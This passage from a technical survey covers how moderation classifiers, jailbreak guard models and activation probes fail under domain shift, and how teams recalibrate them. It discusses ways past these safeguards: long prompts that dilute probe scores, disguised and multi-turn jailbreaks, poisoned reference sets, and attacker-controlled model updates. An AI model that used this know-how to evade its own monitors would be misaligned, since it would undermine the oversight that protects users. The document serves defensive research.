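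A prompt also has no setting like the adaptive SVM's C or L2-SP's α to limit how far adaptation moves the classifier. A sentence about one emoji may change decisions on posts that don't contain it. When Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of the policy they included, 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same. On traffic where 2.7% of posts are harmful, the 4–5% that changed could still outnumber the harmful posts. A team that edits the policy should therefore rerun the guard on posts it has already labelled, including ones unrelated to the new rule.

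## Resetting the decision threshold

The smallest adaptation changes only the score at which the classifier flags an input. This requires the classifier's scores but not its weights, so a guard model that only outputs yes or no can't be adapted this way unless its provider also returns the probability of each answer.

### Why AUROC misses a misplaced threshold

Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. If the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2 in the new domain, the old threshold is only (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 ≈ 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean, and it flags about 6.4% of harmless inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.326 ≈ 3.29 restores the 1% rate.

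The mean and the spread both affect how much the old threshold flags. It would flag 3.4% with the higher mean alone and 2.6% with the wider spread alone.

Suppose also that harmful scores had mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and that the change of domain turned every score s, harmful or harmless, into 0.5 + 1.2s.

| | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
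| New domain, old threshold | 2.33 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |
| New domain, new threshold | 3.29 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |

Stretching and shifting all the scores together keeps every harmful-harmless pair in order, so AUROC stays the same while false flags rise more than sixfold. Recall also rises, so a team that tracked only recall and AUROC would think the classifier had improved. As the tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out, even an accurate AUROC doesn't show where to put the threshold, because it combines all possible operating points into one number.

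Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, showed the same effect on constructed data as part of a study of models compressed to use less memory. Adding a constant to every score left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Refitting the threshold after a large shift recovered 91% of the lost accuracy.

### Frozen thresholds on updated language models

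In a preprint, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how far real thresholds drift. They trained activation probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the language model beneath the probe with an updated version, leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 public model updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 test cases. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

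The worst cell was the update from base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, where the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and no other cell's AUROC changed more. A rule that raises an alarm when AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 would not have raised one in any of the 18 cells.

Shire and Kim say a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. They ran the study in two phases, with very different counts:

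| | Cells | Failed closed | Failed open | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Phase 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Most Phase 1 updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, while most Phase 2 updates went from one instruction-tuned version to another. The difference in counts between the phases doesn't establish that the first kind of update does more damage, because the phases also differed in how the model read the prompts and, for the most part, in the dataset. In addition, a rule fixed in advance determined the Phase 2 updates, but no such rule survives for Phase 1.

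The direction of failure also seems to depend on details of the probe. When Shire and Kim read the activations at the prompt's last position in Phase 2 instead of averaging over the user's message, three cells failed open and none failed closed. That version also used newly selected layers and settings, so the reading position may not be the only cause.

In all ten cells that failed closed, the probe caught more harmful prompts than before but also raised more false flags. In the one cell that failed open, an update between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A team could easily miss this kind of failure, because nobody complains when a harmful prompt goes unflagged.

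When the thresholds were loosened to flag 5% of benign prompts, five cells still failed closed and one failed open.

Small updates can matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model for 25 steps on different datasets. The false-positive rate at the worst layer reached 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 1.6 times with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a team that fine-tunes its model to be safer has reason to check the probe afterwards.

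### Checking and restoring the false-positive rate

A team can check the false-positive rate without labelling anything new if it has kept the harmless prompts that set the threshold. Shire and Kim's check scores these prompts through the old and new models, computes the mean and standard deviation each time, and uses a normal distribution to estimate the share above the threshold T:

estimated change = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

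where Z is a standard normal variable, μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example the ratio is about 6.4.

They compared this with other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and network layer from Phase 1. "Damaged" means the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

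| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated change in the false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count does about as well as the estimate and doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, so it is the obvious first choice. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects changes anywhere in the distribution, including many that don't affect the threshold.

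To reset the threshold, the team scores the same 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moves the threshold until the model flags 1% of them. In the nine Phase 1 cells, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset didn't always restore the old recall. In the worst cell, recall was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after the update with the old threshold, and 35.1% after the reset.

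Resetting the threshold on unlabelled live traffic needs no stored prompts, but it is sensitive to the share of harmful inputs. If a rule always flags the highest-scoring 1% of traffic and 5% of the traffic is harmful, it can catch at most a fifth of the harmful inputs. Shire and Kim tested a similar rule. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% during the update, recall fell to between 20% and 32%. An attacker could cause such a rise by sending more harmful traffic.

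These experiments changed the model beneath the probe but not the users' inputs, so their results apply only partly to a new domain. The false-positive rate still depends only on where harmless scores lie relative to the threshold. But the stored prompts can't be reused to measure those scores, because they come from the old domain. A team moving from forum posts to game chat needs harmless game chat. AUROC may not stay stable either, since new inputs can damage the ranking itself, as they did for Fomin's probes on held-out datasets.

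The reference prompts also have to be protected from tampering by attackers. Shire and Kim found that when high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set, the reset threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts sits at about the tenth-highest score. Lowering the other 990 scores would not change it. If reviewers removed the five highest-scoring prompts as mislabelled, the threshold would drop to roughly the old fifteenth-highest score.

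Which prompts end up in that top ten also depends on chance. Over repeated random samples of 1,000, the true false-positive rate at the tenth-highest score averages 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. About 95% of such thresholds have a true rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. Shire and Kim's averages are close to the target, but they are taken over many resets, and a real team resets its threshold only once.

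Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of harmless examples:

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

where p is the target false-positive rate and r is the relative error that the team will accept, with about 95% confidence.

| Target false-positive rate | Within 50% of target | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
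| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

A few dozen labelled target examples are far too few to set a strict threshold. If a team sets the threshold just above the highest score among 20 harmless examples, the true false-positive rate still has an 82% chance of being over 1%.

When harm is rare, a team can set the threshold from random traffic with few labels. Suppose it draws 6,400 random posts from the new domain and about six are harmful. Reviewers can start at the highest score and work down until they have found 64 harmless posts, which is 1% of the harmless total. That takes about 70 labels, and the score of the last post becomes the threshold. The sample must be random, not drawn from a report queue.

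*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. In seven tests where the share of "ready" cases had changed, keeping the old threshold lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points compared with the best possible threshold. Refitting on eight labelled videos recovered 92.7% of that loss. However, only 13% to 29% of cases were "ready", and even the best threshold beat always answering "not ready" by at most 2.8 points. The system may therefore have learned little more from the eight labels than that "ready" was uncommon. The result may not show that so few labels are enough for harder tasks, such as holding a false-positive rate at 1%.

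Berlin, who works on security detectors at Cisco, recommends refitting the whole scale of scores at each release, using only harmless examples. A calibrated score of 0.5 then always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.3 to a rate of 1%. Systems that block at one score and alert at another can therefore keep their settings when the classifier changes. The argument for using only harmless examples is that malicious inputs change quickly, while harmless ones are more stable and much more plentiful.

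In a test on credit card fraud, Berlin fitted the scale on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on 139,315 others. The false-positive rate was 1.02% at the 1% setting and 0.1005% at the 0.1% setting. Both sets came from a random split of the same data, so this tests the calibration but not whether it holds under drift. In a new domain, harmless traffic has changed by definition, so the team has to collect a new sample.

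### Correcting for changed class proportions

Some teams set their threshold on a probability instead of a false-positive rate, for example by flagging any post whose estimated probability of being harmful is above 50%. That estimate depends on how common harmful posts were in the training data, so it is wrong when that proportion changes.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the standard correction. With two classes, it multiplies the odds of harm by a constant:

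new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

where π is the share of harmful examples in training and π′ the share in the new domain. Suppose 30% of the training examples were harmful, but only 0.1% of real posts are. The constant is then about 0.0023. A post with an old probability of 90% has odds of 9, which fall to 0.021, a probability of about 2%. To be more likely harmful than not after the correction, a post needs an old probability of at least 99.8%. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it is equivalent to raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.998.

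If π′ is unknown, a team can estimate it from the share of inputs that the classifier flags, q:

π′ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates from the old domain. With the recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 1% used in the earlier base-rate example, a flagged share of 1.445% implies that 0.5% of posts are harmful. Source-free teams can use this formula without the old data, as long as somebody recorded the two rates.

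*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the approach to any number of classes. It proves that the estimate converges on the true proportions as the samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or poorly calibrated. The proof requires that each class looks the same as before, that no new class has appeared, and that the classifier's predictions can distinguish the classes. With two classes, the last condition requires only that TPR and FPR differ.

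Saerens and colleagues also proposed an iterative method for classifiers that return probabilities. It corrects each probability using the current estimate of π′, averages the corrected probabilities to update the estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They trained neural networks on balanced medical data and tested them on data where one class made up 20%. The method raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders.

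The estimates were less accurate at the extremes. On artificial data where the true share was 10%, the iterative method gave 14.7%, and the method based on flagged shares gave 18.1%. An error of a few percentage points would be far larger than a true share of 0.1%. Saerens and colleagues also found that correcting when the proportions hadn't changed could slightly reduce accuracy, so they recommend testing for a change first.

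All of these methods assume label shift, so each class must still look as it did before. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier during an outbreak, when more patients have pneumonia but the disease looks much the same on an X-ray. People who post prohibited content, however, change how it looks to get past the classifier.

Suppose harm rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5% of posts, while attackers learn to evade the classifier and cut its recall from 90% to 18%. If the false-positive rate stays at 1%, the classifier flags 1.085% of posts, almost the same as the original 1.089%. The formula would still put harm at about 0.1%, and the team would see no reason to act. The formula can also overestimate harm. If harm stays at 0.1% but harmless posts start to score higher, raising the false-positive rate to 1.36%, the estimate rises to about 0.5%.

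A team can also break the assumption through its choice of posts to label. The labelling mix recommended earlier includes many difficult harmless posts, so its harmless class doesn't look like ordinary harmless traffic. A correction based on the mix's 30% share of harmful posts would therefore be wrong.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and letting their proportions change. This could handle an old scam that becomes more common, but not a new scam designed to look harmless, which belongs to none of the old subclasses.

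### When a new threshold is not enough

Moving the threshold can't separate harmful and harmless inputs that have the same score. In Varshney's experiment, refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy when all the scores had moved together, but only 17% to 37% when the difference between the classes had become weaker relative to the noise.

In the worked example, suppose half of the harmful posts switch to a new tactic and have the same score distribution as harmless ones, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The reset threshold of 3.29 still catches 75% of the posts using the old tactic but only 1% of those using the new one, so overall recall falls to 38%. Catching half of the new-tactic posts would require lowering the threshold to 0.5, which would also flag half of all harmless posts.

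The false-positive rate stays at 1% throughout, so no check based only on the scores of harmless examples can detect the loss. Berlin likewise notes that calibration keeps the false-positive rate stable even for a detector that catches almost nothing.

Shire and Kim deliberately produced such a loss in experiments where the attacker controlled the model update. Recall on one of three targeted harm categories fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five runs, and resetting the threshold didn't restore it. Neither AUROC nor the estimated false-positive rate triggered an alarm. Testing on 47 to 99 held-out, labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss in all three runs, but the researchers designed that test after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it.

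Even a few labelled harmful posts from the new domain can show whether the threshold is the problem. For each missed post, the team can work out what share of harmless posts score at least as high. In the worked example, lowering the threshold to catch a missed post that scored 2.9 would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.3%, which may be acceptable. Catching one that scored 0.8 would raise the rate to 40%, so the team would need a different decision function instead, perhaps with new features.

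## Adapting classifiers for content moderation and misuse detection

Few published moderation studies adapt a trained classifier using only a handful of human labels. Most replace some of the labels with machine-written examples or a written policy, and some start from a general language model. These studies still show roughly how much a small amount of new data can restore a classifier's performance when the way people write changes, rather than the camera.

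### New slang and new languages

Extremist forums develop words that outsiders don't recognise and that a classifier trained elsewhere hasn't learned to score as harmful. *IYKYK* (2025) adapted language models to posts from two such forums, Stormfront and Incels, before training them to classify radical content. The adapted models did better in most configurations. When the models were also trained to predict ideology, macro-F1 (F1 computed for each class and then averaged) for the level of radicalisation rose by up to 5.2%. Stormfront posts helped with anti-immigrant hate speech and Incels posts helped with misogyny, so a team has to know which community a new word comes from before this method can help much.

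In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) studied 14 languages to see when training data in one language helps detect hate speech in another. Linguistic similarity predicted success best, while the datasets' overlap in time and differences in size mattered less. A team with several source classifiers and no labels in the new language can start with the classifier for the most similar language. Even if the team has two or three labelled posts, this is probably safer than using them to rank the classifiers.

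Target labels alone can be a poor substitute for a good source. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech datasets for African languages, tests SetFit, which fine-tunes a general sentence encoder on pairs of labelled examples. Its average score was 35.5 out of 100 with no examples, 42.8 with 5 shots, 46.4 with 10 and 52.9 with 20. Results varied widely between languages. With 20 shots, the score for Swahili rose from 35.3 to 74.7, but the score for Tigrinya fell from 47.3 to 39.0.

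### Adapting hate-speech detectors to new events

News events give people new targets for hate speech and new things to say about existing targets. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted two detectors already trained on hate speech, LFTW-RoBERTa and Cardiff-RoBERTa, to six topics from the news: anti-Asian hate, ageism, vaccines, masks, the US Capitol riot and the war between Russia and Ukraine. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model.

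For this step, language models wrote posts on each topic from the viewpoints of 200 speaker profiles, and several automated judges labelled the posts without human labelling. This produced 540 examples, about 90 per topic, balanced between hateful and harmless. The test used a separate benchmark, New-Wave Hate.

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | Gap between best and worst topic, before | Gap after |
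|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 63.2% | 69.9% | 35.0 points | 22.3 points |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 61.1% | 72.7% | 36.0 points | 18.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 76.7% | 17.2 points | 15.3 points |

The largest gains came on topics the detectors had handled badly. Cardiff-RoBERTa rose from 40.7% to 67.9% on masks, but only from 76.7% to 79.5% on anti-Asian hate, where the old vocabulary presumably still worked. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a hosted classifier the researchers did not adapt, scored 48.7% overall and 12.4% on masks. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the prompted commercial models, scored 69.8%, about the same as the adapted LFTW-RoBERTa.

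Some of the figures for commercial models are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of hateful posts about ageism and masks. With a recall of 3%, F1 can't exceed 6%, yet they report F1 scores of 34.7% and 28.2% for those topics. The before-and-after comparison doesn't depend on these numbers.

A more practical doubt is that all six topics had been in the news for years, so the models that wrote the examples had probably been trained on plenty of text about them. A language model can't write realistic posts using a code word that appeared last week unless someone explains the word first.

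Adaptation can also make a detector worse on data it already handled well. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Cardiff-RoBERTa on 67,000 synthetic posts about 34 identity groups. Its average F1 over four older benchmarks rose by 0.5 points, but its F1 on Davidson, a collection of tweets, fell from 90.8% to 84.6%.

The variety of the synthetic data mattered as well as the amount. With 10,000 training examples, all written by one language model about five groups, a detector reached an average F1 of 69.1%. Covering all 34 groups raised this to 75.8%, and using eight language models for the same five groups raised it to 76.1%. With 2,000 examples, going from one group and one model to all 34 groups and eight models added only 1.7 points, so variety may help less with only a few hundred examples.

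### Guessing labels for toxic posts

*U-GIFT* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on 2 to 1,000 labelled posts and 10,000 unlabelled ones. It starts from a general language model such as BERT, so it builds a new classifier rather than adapting an existing one. The model first learns from the labelled posts. It then classifies 1,000 random unlabelled posts 30 times each, with different parts of the network switched off each time, and takes the majority answer as the label. The 500 posts with the most consistent answers become training data for the next round.

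In the 5-shot setting, the method improved performance by 14.92% over the same model trained on the labels alone. Song and colleagues used two main datasets, Jigsaw (comments from Wikipedia discussion pages) and HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab). The method did better on the Wikipedia comments, which are longer and more orderly.

The gain shrinks under conditions closer to a real platform. With ten labelled Jigsaw comments, accuracy rose by 9.25 points when a third of the unlabelled comments were toxic and by 4.25 points when none were. The smaller gain can't have come from new toxic examples. Half of the 400 test posts were toxic, so the accuracy figures are also a poor guide to false flags when one post in 1,000 is harmful.

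Like SHOT, the method can reinforce confident mistakes, such as classifying a harmful post as harmless in all 30 passes. The formula that weights the guessed labels also appears to contain an error. It gives more weight to posts on which the model's predictions vary, although Song and colleagues say they want training to focus on posts with stable predictions.

### Changing the policy instead of the classifier

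A change in a platform's rules is concept shift with a known cause, because the platform wrote the new rule. Several recent systems therefore take the text of the rule as input instead of learning the rule from new labels.

*CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model that takes the policy as text, so a team can adapt it by editing the policy. Its developers trained it on "contradictory" examples to make it follow the policy it is given instead of a memorised one. They report that it is about 1% the size of a frontier model and can run on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps its models and prompt fixed and stores past cases in a library. When the policy changes, a team updates the library, and the new policy can introduce new labels.

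*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) uses one model to describe a post in words and another to apply the policy to that description. Because the second model reads only text, its developers can create training examples by rewriting descriptions of harmless posts. They report that a policy model trained without any real violating examples achieved an F1 for violations within 0.2% (relative) of that of a model trained on all the data.

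That result depends on the description including the detail that decides the case, which a generic summary can omit, as the developers acknowledge. Unless the first model has learned that the drug-sale emoji matters, it may produce a description such as "a friendly message with a leaf symbol", which gives the policy model nothing to act on. A model that reads the policy needs much less labelling when the platform causes the change, but it helps against a new evasion tactic only after somebody has spotted and described the tactic.

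### From Few-Shot Learner to language models at Meta and OpenAI

Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) introduced Few-Shot Learner, a system for Facebook and Instagram that worked in more than 100 languages. Meta said that collecting and labelling data for a new kind of harmful content usually took several months, but that the system could respond within weeks.

Few-Shot Learner classified a post by predicting whether it supported a sentence such as "This is hate speech", so changing the sentence gave the system a new task. It could work from a policy description alone, from a description with fewer than 50 labelled examples, or after fine-tuning on a small training set. Its training already included years of labelled violations and borderline posts, so the few new examples supplemented a very large number of old ones.

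Meta reported that users saw harmful posts less often after the launch than before, but it published no error rates. It also said the method beat other few-shot methods by 12% on average, and by up to 55%.

Meta has since moved towards large language models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company was testing enforcement tools built on them. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already taken over about half of human review requests. Meta trains them on past decisions by human reviewers, so the training data have the selection bias described earlier.

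Meta expects the new systems to suit fields such as drug sales and scams, which it described, according to RTÉ, as "areas where adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics". The public evidence doesn't test that expectation. In Meta's own tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations, but these are averages over all kinds of content. Employees told the Guardian that the systems often remove acceptable posts and have difficulty with nuance, particularly outside English, as summarised in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* lists coded language, a common way to hide a sale, among the remaining weaknesses.

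OpenAI's earlier moderation system, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al., 2022), took a different approach to domain shift. OpenAI had labelled text from public datasets, but the classifier had to work on its customers' traffic. The system therefore used domain-adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict which domain a text came from, using the classifier's internal features. The classifier is trained to make that prediction fail while still predicting the labels, which pushes it towards features that both domains share.

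Domain-adversarial training needs examples from the source and target domains at the same time, so a team without the source data can't use it. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a moderation model based on GPT-4o. It has also released guard models that read a written policy, such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which *SafePyramid* tested.

### Rapid response to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. Developers often put a guard model in front of the main model to catch such prompts. When people find a new way past the guard, it faces the same problem as a toxicity classifier. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some attacks will get through and adapting the guard quickly after seeing a few of them.

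Their benchmark contains six known attack strategies. For each one, the defender sees between 1 and 25 successful attacks. A language model then makes 1,000 attempts to write synthetic variants that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. The defender combines these variants with ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and uses them to adapt. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of doing so:

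| Method | Use of the examples | Result on altered versions of the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains the guard model with LoRA | Best of the five |
| Few-shot guard | Puts the five most similar known attacks in the guard's prompt | Held up better than text patterns or embeddings |
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks | Much worse than on the original strategies |
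| Embedding classifier | Fits a logistic regression to a numerical summary of each prompt | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Defence prompt | Adds a short safety text to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

The tests used Llama Guard 2 to protect three models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. After one example per attack strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%.

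Text patterns and the embedding classifier generalised worst. Peng and colleagues don't explain why, but the reason probably lies in how the methods work. A text pattern matches particular strings, so it fails when the wording changes. The embedding classifier is a form of linear probing on a small frozen network and has the limits of that approach. The few-shot guard picked its examples with the same embeddings but did better, probably because the guard model then read the whole prompt.

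The synthetic variants accounted for much of the improvement. One comparison started from one attack per strategy and pooled results for the original and altered strategies. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, but 1.3% of the time with 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy. The training sets were the same size, so the difference came from variety. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less, with the strongest reducing attack success by about 40% compared with the weakest.

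Peng and colleagues also reset the guard's threshold after fine-tuning so that the system refused the same share of prompts as before. Without this step, a guard could appear to improve just by blocking more. However, they set the threshold on the training data, and a model usually separates its own training examples better than new ones. Refusals rose slightly on new WildChat prompts.

### What the rapid-response test leaves out

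Peng and colleagues wrote a fixed set of altered strategies in advance to imitate an attacker who modifies an old method. No attacker saw the adapted guard's decisions or tried to get around it, so the 93.6% measures how well the guard generalises to changes the researchers chose. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may be able to design attacks for its particular weaknesses. The defender has also seen at least one example of every strategy in the benchmark.

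The method assumes that someone notices successful attacks afterwards. A language-model judge identifies them in the benchmark, but in practice a developer has to find them through monitoring, reports or rewards for outside researchers. The guard can't learn from attacks that go undetected. The expansion step can also turn one planted or mislabelled example into hundreds of synthetic ones.

The false-alarm test was easy in one respect, because WildChat's creators had filtered the dataset for inappropriate content with OpenAI's moderation system and another toxicity detector. This probably removed many of the harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that a stricter guard is most likely to block, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The harmless prompts used for training also came from WildChat, so the guard may have become better at recognising WildChat in particular. Peng and colleagues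 say this probably explains part of the low refusal rate.

Rapid response works better against serious harms that require weeks of help from a jailbroken model, because the developer has time to notice and fix the vulnerability. When a single answer is enough to do serious damage, a later fix comes too late, and Peng and colleagues consider rapid response alone inadequate.

Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, adopted a similar plan for its own models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it would look for jailbreaks with a bug bounty, offline classifiers and threat-intelligence partners. It expected to fix many of them quickly by training a new classifier on synthetic jailbreaks similar to those it had found. This was an expectation, not a measured result.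 Classifiers that block prompts in real time remained the main defence.

### Probes for Gemini

A guard model runs on every prompt, which can take a lot of compute for a service with many users. An activation probe needs far less because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

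The training data consisted almost entirely of short prompts. The researchers tested the probes on long prompts, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks and prompts that a language model had rewritten to disguise a harmful request. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed, and the last column shows the share of harmless long prompts it flagged.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Disguised requests | Harmless long prompts flagged |
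|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

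Long prompts hurt performance most. The linear probe scores each token, roughly a word or part of a word, and averages the scores, so harmless text can dilute the score of a harmful request. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but it can still miss a short harmful request in a prompt that long.

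The rolling attention probe instead computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest one. In the same example, its score would be +10 at either length. But taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, which have many more chances to produce a stray high score. One probe that used only the highest token scores missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

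Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, cutting the attention probe's miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it took 22 times the training resources. It helped much less with conversations and disguised requests, and it slightly increased the misses on known jailbreaks. The more varied data thus mainly helped with the kind of shift it represented. Although 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks spread over several turns, the rolling probe still missed about a quarter of such attacks.

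Kramár and colleagues state that "our techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". In their test, 42.5% of disguised requests got past the rolling probe, but this figure doesn't show how often an attacker who adapts to the probe would succeed, because a language model rewrote each request only once, without seeing the probe's score. The researchers had first tried a more elaborate method with repeated feedback, but it worked no better, so they used the simpler one. An attacker who can test many versions against the deployed probe may do better than either method.

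### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. Prompts in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash for the final decision.

The best cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that 8% of prompts were sent to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. They estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

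A cascade corrects the probe's errors only when the probe is unsure. If a disguised request scores below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends it to the language model. Flash missed about half as many disguised requests as the rolling probe, but a cascade gets that advantage only for the requests that reach Flash. Sending a small random sample of low-scoring prompts to the language model would help reveal such misses.

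A change of domain can also move scores into the uncertain range. If the share sent to Flash rose from 8% to 40%, the language-model bill would rise about fivefold even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A sudden increase in that share is a useful sign that the probe no longer fits its traffic.

### Labels, speed, cost and false alarms

A dash in the table means that the source gives no figure.

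| Case | Labelled data for the new task | Running cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted hate-speech detectors, Zhang and colleagues | 540 synthetic posts, labelled by models | One small model per post | – |
| Few-Shot Learner, Meta | From none to under 50 examples | – | – |
| Fine-tuned guard, Peng and colleagues | One attack per strategy, plus thousands of synthetic attacks and harmless prompts | An 8-billion-parameter guard on every prompt | Slight rise on ordinary chat |
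| Rolling attention probe, Kramár and colleagues | 3,175 prompts for training and about 8,800 for choosing settings | Under 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security prompts |

The small numbers in the second column leave out other data that the methods relied on. The guard that adapts to "one example" also needs up to 6,000 prompts known to be harmless, and Few-Shot Learner had already trained on years of labelled violations. A team with only 20 labelled posts should not expect the same results. The probe needs the least compute to run but needed the most labelled data, including attacks and harmless security questions that experts had curated.

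False alarms deserve more attention than most of these sources give them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the probe would flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary coding prompts. If 100 short attacks were added to that million, it would catch about 91 of them, so roughly one flag in 78 would be correct. That may be acceptable when a flag only sends the prompt to a second classifier, but not when it suspends an account. People who do legitimate work in areas close to the harm are the most likely to be affected. The probe flagged 6.7% of single harmless questions about security and 11.5% of harmless conversations about it, although the second figure seems to be based on only 61 conversations.

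Only Meta gave a time for the whole process, weeks instead of months. Retraining may be the shorter part of it. Suppose an attack succeeds 40 times a day, takes ten days to notice, and takes one more day to block by retraining the classifier. It succeeds 440 times. Halving the retraining time would prevent 20 of those successes, and halving the time to notice the attack would prevent 200.

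## Why adaptation fails when the attacker chooses or probes the new domain

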